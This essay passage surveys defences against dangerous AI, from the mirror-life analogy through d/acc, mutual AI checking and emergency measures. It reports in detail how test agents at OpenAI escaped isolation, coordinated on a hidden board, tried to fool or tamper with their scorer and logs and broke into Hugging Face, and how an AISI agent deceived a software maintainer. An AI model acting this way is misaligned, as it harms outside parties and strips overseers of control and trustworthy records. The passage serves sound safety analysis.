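Most of these proposals would not restrict individual mirror molecules, because the molecules may make useful medicines and cannot multiply. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, treats the distinction between mirror components and anything capable of self-replication as central to regulation. The United Nations University calls the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. The Foresight Institute had earlier drawn a similar line, at machines that could replicate in the natural environment.

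*Mirror Life*, published in July 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because containment would become impossible once a viable organism existed and knowledge of how to make it had spread. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises RAND's case against relying on adaptive rules, which is that there may be few warning signs before the first successful experiment and it may be too late afterwards.

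The argument for preventing mirror bacteria is very similar to the argument for settling an AI's goals before switching it on, even though a mirror bacterium has no foresight. In both cases, the first failure might be irreversible. A danger can therefore call for prevention even when its source is not intelligent. Prevention is also easier to agree on for mirror bacteria than for AI, because Adamala and colleagues see few benefits in making them that scientists could not get in other ways.

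### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test as 898 computer-security tasks, in each of which an agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

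OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but some found ways to exchange messages and get online. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

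Being blocked seems to have strongly affected which tasks agents discussed on the board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed. Agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that some tried increasingly risky approaches as they put more effort into reasoning.

METR says the agents were trying to get a passing mark. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving their tasks. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, though it agrees that many of them continued because of their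 reasoning about the scorer.

The scorer made no such check, and the agents did not know that they had nothing to gain from Hugging Face. They had built up a detailed picture of the people and programs judging them, but an important part of it was wrong. This mistake caused the attack, whereas mistakes of this kind helped the defenders in the earlier calculation about planners.

The incident closely matches Omohundro's warning that even a chess robot could break into other machines. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and passwords that might help the group.

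Another possible explanation involves less foresight. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding successful behaviour, and it found that agents probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts more and more often during a training run that contributed to the model most responsible. The training rewarded some of this behaviour. Like Ofria's programs, the agents acquired habits that nobody wanted from a process that favoured whatever scored well. But the agents could also use those habits in unfamiliar situations and write out plans for doing so, which Ofria's programs could not.

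The agents also posted their discoveries on the board, where hundreds of others could use them straight away. On Baym's plate, by contrast, a highly resistant mutant trapped behind the edge could not help the bacteria in front of it. To get information for the rest, some agents ran experiments that might spoil their own chances. The agents did not have to copy themselves to do this, and their number grew as OpenAI started more of them.

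Agents also interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to stop. Some read the board and refused to join in; one called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Agents in similar situations therefore made different choices, and someone who considered only what an optimizer could gain would not have predicted the refusals.

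OpenAI's security team changed its defences without knowing what it was defending against. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, the team closed one known weakness and rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild happened to erase an earlier message board, but on 8 July, the day it finished, agents set up a new board and got back online. A different team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the people leading the July response did not understand its significance.

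Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and staff connected it to the attack the next day. By then agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI ended the later activity by stopping the remaining test runs, but the attack on Hugging Face had already died down because many agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended then.

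METR's conclusions have limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they used AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the investigation.

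### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a smaller incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that the testers had not authorised. The published counts give this breakdown:

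| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The agents took no unsanctioned action in 92 percent of the runs, but the rate varied widely between models. About one Mythos 5 run in five included an unsanctioned action, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other models took none, but this is only weak evidence that they rarely do so, since they had about nine runs each on average. If their true rate were 3 percent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs combined.

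The runs were not independent either. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and later agents found and used messages and materials it had left. The one-in-five figure could therefore be too high for an agent that starts without such help, and it applies only to this challenge under these conditions.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and deceived the person who approves changes, who refused the code. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

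As at OpenAI, some agents had reason to think they were stuck, because mistakes in the instructions for a number of runs made it seem that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the mistakes cannot fully explain the behaviour. AISI is not sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought the situation was a fictional test.

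No agent broke out of AISI's closed test environment or tried to. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this incident provides little evidence of whether the agents could have bypassed a barrier. It does show how some of them used access that their operators had provided for another purpose, like the data link in Vinge's example.

The unsanctioned activity started on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. An hour would be far too slow against anything like Vinge's prisoner, but it was fast enough against these agents, whose actions staff could still read, understand and interrupt.

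### Safeguards that were switched off

Both organisations had weakened their safeguards to find out what the models could do. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous computer-security work. OpenAI had left out many of the protections in the versions its customers use, and the monitors that read agents' written reasoning were not running on these tests. The two incidents are therefore poor evidence about how well a full set of defences would work.

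OpenAI later measured the effect of one part of that protection. When it ran the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100. That reduction may matter less when there are many agents. If one agent in 10,000 would still start a break-in, there would be an 86 percent chance that at least one of 20,000 agents did. If that agent could tell the others what it had found, the defenders would be relying on most of them being unwilling to use it.

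OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, better monitoring would have removed one of the conditions of the optimizer argument, that the agents have time to work unnoticed. But OpenAI made this estimate afterwards, knowing what to look for, and the agents in July were not trying to get past a monitor that was reading their reasoning.

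The AI agents were trying to alter the records of their own actions because they thought the scorer would read them. METR found that agents had succeeded in parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A monitor that relies on such records will miss whatever an agent has changed, so its operators also have to prevent agents from altering the records.

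## Proposals to defend against AI rather than rely on alignment alone

OpenAI and AISI stopped their agents in July 2026 by ending the runs, which would have worked whatever the agents' goals were. People who want more defences of this kind mostly support alignment research too, but they doubt that it will always succeed or that everyone who builds a powerful AI will use it.

Defence can also deal with dangers that alignment leaves in place. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that a superintelligence that obeyed a doomsday cult could do enormous harm. He thinks the basic problem is how much power such a system gives to its user or to itself. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online essay, adds that if people could stop an AI when it tried to do harm, they would also be safe from an obedient AI controlled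 by a rogue state or by a company trying to seize power. Developers could then publish powerful models for anyone to download without risking human extinction.

Nielsen warns that some threats may be almost impossible to defend against. For example, he finds it plausible that a form of grey goo is easy to make and hard to stop. If so, people could protect themselves only by preventing its development. He also expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of such threats.

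### AI systems that check one another

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler returned to his 1986 idea of AI systems that check one another. He argues that superintelligence need not be a single agent with plans for the world. Developers already build separate systems for separate tasks, and they could automate more and more of this work, including building new AI systems. People would then have superhuman services for engineering, medicine or programming. Each would take a task, use limited time and computing power, return a result and stop.

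This weakens one premise of the optimizer argument, that some harmful action scores higher than any harmless one. If a system's score depends only on the bridge design it returns today, taking over a data centre would do little to raise that score. But a system given a limited task can still act outside it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only supposed to solve computer-security puzzles.

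Critics also objected that several superintelligent systems would cooperate against people. Drexler replied in an online essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), that such cooperation would be fragile. Suppose one system designs a factory with a hidden dangerous feature, and others check the design for faults. The plan works only if every system that notices the feature stays silent. Developers can make this less likely by training the systems differently, limiting their communication, giving them no memory of earlier tasks and rewarding them for exposing one another's faults.

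The benefit of adding checkers depends on how independent they are. If each of ten checkers has a 50 percent chance of reporting the feature, and their decisions are independent, the chance that none reports it is about 0.1 percent. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that a flaw in their training keeps all of them from reporting it, the chance that none does rises to about 5.1 percent, and adding more checkers with the same flaw cannot bring it below 5 percent.

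Several people raised this problem in an online discussion that Kokotajlo (2025) opened with *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote that even thousands of leading AI companies would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden thought that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned ones, they would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

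Another participant suggested that one of those systems might do better by siding with people. If three AI systems shared the future equally, each would get a third, but people could offer 80 percent to the one that helped them defeat the other two. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce such a deal, and that the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. Any tool it gave them for checking its honesty could be faulty in a way they would not notice. Finnveden agreed that cooperation among the AI systems was not certain, but thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer on that scale.

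A defence made of AI systems still needs some alignment. At least one checker must report what it finds, and a superintelligence that makes a deal with people must keep it. This requires less than aligning every system with human values, because a checker could do its job even if its only goal were to find faults in factory designs. People would still have to know which checkers to believe. If nine approve a design and one objects, the one that objects could be the only honest system or the only broken one. Eli Lifland, who also took part in the discussion, thought that being able to evaluate alignment might matter more than being able to build an aligned system of human ability.

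Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a book chapter published online, applies mutual checking to machines that use force. It describes two dangers. As technology spreads, ever smaller groups may be able to kill everyone. But a world government strong enough to prevent this would be a single point of failure, because a bad ruler could capture it or a mistake at the top could destroy everyone.

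The proposed answer is a "multipolar active shield". Sensors would look for dangerous uses of biotechnology, nanotechnology and robots, and machines would intervene when the sensors found one. Different parties would run different parts of the shield, and each part would watch the others as well as the outside world. If one part turned against people, the rest would combine to stop it. The Foresight Institute calls this a "mutually suspicious" system because nobody has to assume that any one part is incorruptible.

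To limit the surveillance this requires, the sensors would encrypt what they recorded and reveal it only when it met criteria people had agreed in advance. The Foresight Institute compares this to a dog that reacts only to bags containing explosives, so its handler learns nothing else about the contents. But the parts of the shield could detect one another's use of force much more easily than secret leaks of information, so people would have to trust that a system designed to hide data was not also passing it to someone.

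Mutual suspicion among the shield's parts works only while most of them are sound. Nine of ten equal parts can overpower one that goes wrong, but if six share a design flaw, the other four are outnumbered. The chapter covers physical threats and leaves AI to the next, so it does not cover what would happen if a superintelligence got into several parts at once. It suggests that if many powers exist before much greater intelligences emerge, those intelligences could take over some of the work of keeping the balance.

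### Making society harder to attack

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies better suited to protection than to attack. He proposed this in a November 2023 essay, which the d/acc research group describes as a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He calls the idea d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, and the *d* also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, reports that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First has launched a programme for companies working on it.

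Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, illustrates the idea with an imaginary epidemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and within a day of scientists sequencing the virus, people's pocket air testers can detect it. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. The disease dies out within two months. Nobody has to find out who started it, and the same filters would work against a virus that was natural, made by a terrorist or made by an AI.

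*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, July 2025) applies this to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a misaligned superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the attacker's abilities grow enormously while everybody else's defences barely change, even though medicine in the scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in people's buildings.

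Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make a factor of 18, though he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles. A person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a factor of 18 would reduce that to one or fewer, but a factor of 10 would not. The measures also overlap, since someone who stays at home benefits less from clean air at work. These figures are for existing diseases, whereas a superintelligence could design its attack with air filters in mind.

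He thinks a good chance of failing even partially would deter an AI that already had a powerful position, though he does not claim that the defenders would win cleanly. This deterrence works only if the AI does not value success vastly more than what it already has. The same condition applies to deterring a confined machine from trying to escape.

Buterin is also more optimistic about computer security than many specialists. He argues that a superintelligent bug-finder would help an attacker find many bugs if nobody else had one, but that if everyone had one, developers could use it before releasing their software and might eventually leave no bugs for attackers to find in the most important code. His evidence includes a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the trend comes from a survey he had an AI tool compile. He also argues that if a hundred million superintelligent programs cannot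 write secure code, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. That would be a good reason to expect less of the attacker too, although finding one bug may be easier than removing them all.

Buterin wants everyone to have a loyal personal AI to protect them from persuasion. If a superintelligent AI tried to persuade them, they would have the help of an analyser only slightly less capable. Yudkowsky doubted that such help would arrive in time, and asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions that other AI systems have encouraged. Kokotajlo replied that in his scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. This defence therefore also requires alignment, at least of the small AI systems on people's phones.

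### Who builds the defences

Filters and secure software do not need to be aligned, but the AI systems that design them might need to be. Kokotajlo and Demski both pointed out that in *AI 2027* the most capable AI systems are all on the same side, and people depend on them for new technology. Those systems could fail to invent a defence that would seriously hinder them, or could produce a poor version of it.

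Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought people might catch AIs holding back in this way. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it to stop. Kokotajlo replied that experts disagree about priorities all the time. An AI could fund plenty of good projects to look cooperative while neglecting the few that mattered, and its overseers would never agree that this proved bad intentions.

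The two also disagreed about how large a lead an attacker would need. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too much for defenders to overcome. If AI had made research ten times as fast, six months would bring five years of progress at the old rate. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another and at least one had an aligned AI, but he expected alignment work to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lead might be survivable, because an AI trying to take over would need physical equipment that could take years to build.

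Buterin accepts that defence depends on this gap. He writes that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He therefore wants AI abilities to spread widely, and worries about people who try to make one trustworthy company or country win the race. If the winner's AI turned out to be misaligned, he argues, nobody else would have the means to resist it. But spreading abilities widely also creates more opportunities for misuse, so whether it makes people safer depends on how well the filters, sensors and secure software work by then.

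He also concedes that his defences may take too long to build. The criticism he found most convincing was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, which is too soon to rely on defence alone. If he became convinced that legal liability was not enough, he would support a way to switch off 90 to 99 percent of the world's AI computing power for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The same signatures would apply to every machine, so nobody could exempt just one.

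Any one body could start a pause by refusing to sign, which is useful in an emergency but makes accidental pauses likely. If each body had a 1 percent chance of failing to sign in any given week, there would be about a 79 percent chance of at least one pause in a year. Buterin regards the switch as a stopgap because he expects laptops to match a supercomputer's capabilities about five years later. His other proposal, legal liability, could apply to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. A company in Hugging Face's position would then have a strong financial reason to improve its security before an attack.

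### Adapting as harms appear

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the falling cost of building AI. In 2020, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models, each using more computing power than GPT-3 required. As costs fall further, governments will find it harder to supervise everyone who can build a dangerous system, and some developers will leave out safeguards or fail to protect their models from theft.

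Bernardi and colleagues separate measures that change an AI system, including alignment training, from measures that reduce the harm a given system can do. They compare the second kind to adapting to climate change instead of cutting emissions. One example of harm they give is a criminal using AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets.

| Measure | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
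| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or more costly | Keep staff names and contact details private |
| Defence | Make the attempt less likely to succeed | Warn staff about suspicious emails and let very few people see the secrets |
| Remedy | Reduce the damage after it succeeds | Keep some misleading documents among the real ones |

If each of the three measures halved the risk at its own stage, the expected damage would fall by seven-eighths, although none would be very strong alone. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people have adapted to other technologies in this way. In Britain, pedestrian deaths rose as cars spread, and speed limits and safety campaigns later helped to reduce them.

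People learned to make roads safer partly from accidents, and each accident left nearly everybody alive to apply the lesson. Learning from failures also suits AI-assisted fraud, which likewise causes many small losses. It suits a superintelligence much less well if the first serious attack could leave nobody to apply the lesson. Bernardi and colleagues say people can adapt in advance, but that requires guessing which attacks are coming. They include gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples, but don't claim to know how likely it is or how well their measures would work against it.

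### Rejecting the capability gap

Most of these proposals try to keep the capability gap small. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that an unbounded gap will open. They think AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and governments need a long time to reorganise their work around a new technology. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that people are far more powerful than their ancestors because of their tools and institutions, and that AI will be one of those tools.

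On this view, defenders can use monitoring, audits, automatic cut-outs and strict limits on what each program may do, as engineers already do with other software, so they do not have to outwit a superintelligence unaided. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is often the wrong place to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for advertising or fraud, but the recipient's email filter can check the sender, links and attachments.

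Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip maximizer scenario by arguing that a system that took its instructions so literally would fail at small jobs long before anybody trusted it with enough power to threaten the world. This is a good reply if the fault appears early, but Bostrom's treacherous turn describes a system that does small jobs well because it is waiting for larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem to solve during development and use, so they rely on tests that a deceptive system has a reason to pass.

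Their argument also relies on organisations being slow to hand over control. Hospitals and banks may well be slow, but AI developers test their newest agents with powerful tools and sometimes with many safeguards switched off. The agents' break-ins in July 2026 show that AI can cause harm outside a laboratory before businesses have widely adopted it. Because those agents were not superintelligent, the break-ins do not show that the gap will become unbounded.

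### Emergency measures

If all this failed, governments might have to fight an AI that had already spread. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice and on a global scale. He assumes the AI threatens people's survival or the continuity of government, so even very destructive measures might be worthwhile.

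One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and nobody can know how well the method works without trying it. The pulses could also cripple the electricity supply and communications that people would need to keep fighting, while a well-prepared AI might recover from backups. The explosions would also look like the start of a war to other nuclear powers.

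Another option is to shut down the internet so that the AI could not spread or coordinate its copies. Vermeer doubts anyone could shut it down completely, because it has many alternative routes controlled by many organisations in different countries. A clever AI might find ways round a partial shutdown. People would also lose services they rely on for money, transport and public safety, and would have to organise the removal of the AI without the internet.

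The remaining option is to send other AI programs against the hostile AI. Vermeer describes two kinds, both speculative. The first, "digital vermin", would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the hostile AI needs. They would have to change themselves as they spread, or the AI could learn to remove them. They would therefore both copy themselves and evolve, whereas the nanotechnology writers had spent years looking for replicators that could not evolve and defenders that did not need to copy themselves. Vermeer would like digital vermin to have a kill switch, but treats it as optional in an emergency, partly because the hostile AI might find and use it.

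The second kind, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the hostile AI and delete it. It might have one large advantage, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the hostile AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines. But it would have to be capable enough to win while staying under human control or aligned with people, and Vermeer thinks these requirements may conflict. A defender that had to wait for human approval could lose to an opponent that did not. So even this last line of defence depends on control or alignment, and its operators would have to trust a very capable AI during an emergency.

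Vermeer concludes that the existing technical tools would probably not be effective. He finds AI tools more promising than the other two options and suggests combining several measures, but he emphasizes preventing such an emergency most. He considers only measures that one country could take quickly and with worldwide effect, so he leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres, for example. He says that countries that had planned together in advance would have more options.

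Some planning for defence against AI has begun. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to know who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. In a real attack, officials who mistakenly blamed a foreign government might start a conflict with a country whose help they needed.

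### Layers behind alignment

AI developers increasingly combine alignment with outside defences. In papers from September 2026, OpenAI treats monitoring as a layer behind alignment, and asks for safety cases that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar combination, in which developers try to train an aligned model and use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the training fails.

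It makes sense to assess the layers together because they may not fail independently. Suppose alignment training, containment and monitoring each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together in 0.1 percent of cases. But a system whose alignment has failed may work against the other two layers. If each of those then fails half the time, all three fail in 2.5 percent of cases, which is 25 times as often. Evaluators who measured only each layer's 90 percent success rate would not detect this difference.

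The combination still protects people better than alignment alone, which in this example would fail 10 percent of the time. Outside layers may do even better against small alignment mistakes, because a slightly misaligned system may not try to get around them. Governments can add protection outside the developers' buildings. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's AI strategy, even when the country is competing with others.

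### How these defences compare with nanotechnology shields

Drexler's 1986 shield gave the defender a lead of up to a million years' worth of engineering. The newer proposals mostly try to prevent anyone from having such a lead. Buterin wants the second-strongest AI to stay close behind the strongest, and the Foresight Institute wants many powers that can restrain one another. This removes the need to trust one leading force, but the defender loses the advantage that made Drexler confident of winning. If a misaligned AI did get far ahead, it would have that advantage instead.

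Drexler planned for engineers to practise in sealed laboratories by setting attackers and defenders against each other before any real attack. The Foresight Institute still sees an opportunity for this with nanotechnology, because people will probably be able to simulate dangerous machines well before they can build them. AI is easier to practise against in one respect, because developers can run the same model thousands of times and change the defence between runs. But they can practise only against the models they have, and a defence that stops this year's model may not stop a more capable one. Practice can also be dangerous, as it was when a test led to the Hugging Face break-in.

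Joy thought a nanotechnological shield too dangerous to deploy, and some of the newer defences have the same problem. The Foresight Institute acknowledges "the great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". It also has no simple answer to the danger that one country would attack another to stop it finishing a shield first. Vermeer's self-copying programs could get out of control, and his electromagnetic pulses would certainly harm the people they were meant to save.

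Buterin tries to avoid this by preferring defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". Air filters, vaccines and secure software are much harder to turn against the people they protect than a fleet of armed machines. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone enough body armour is not feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the most powerful AI systems have to be aligned, although people might survive some weaker misaligned ones.
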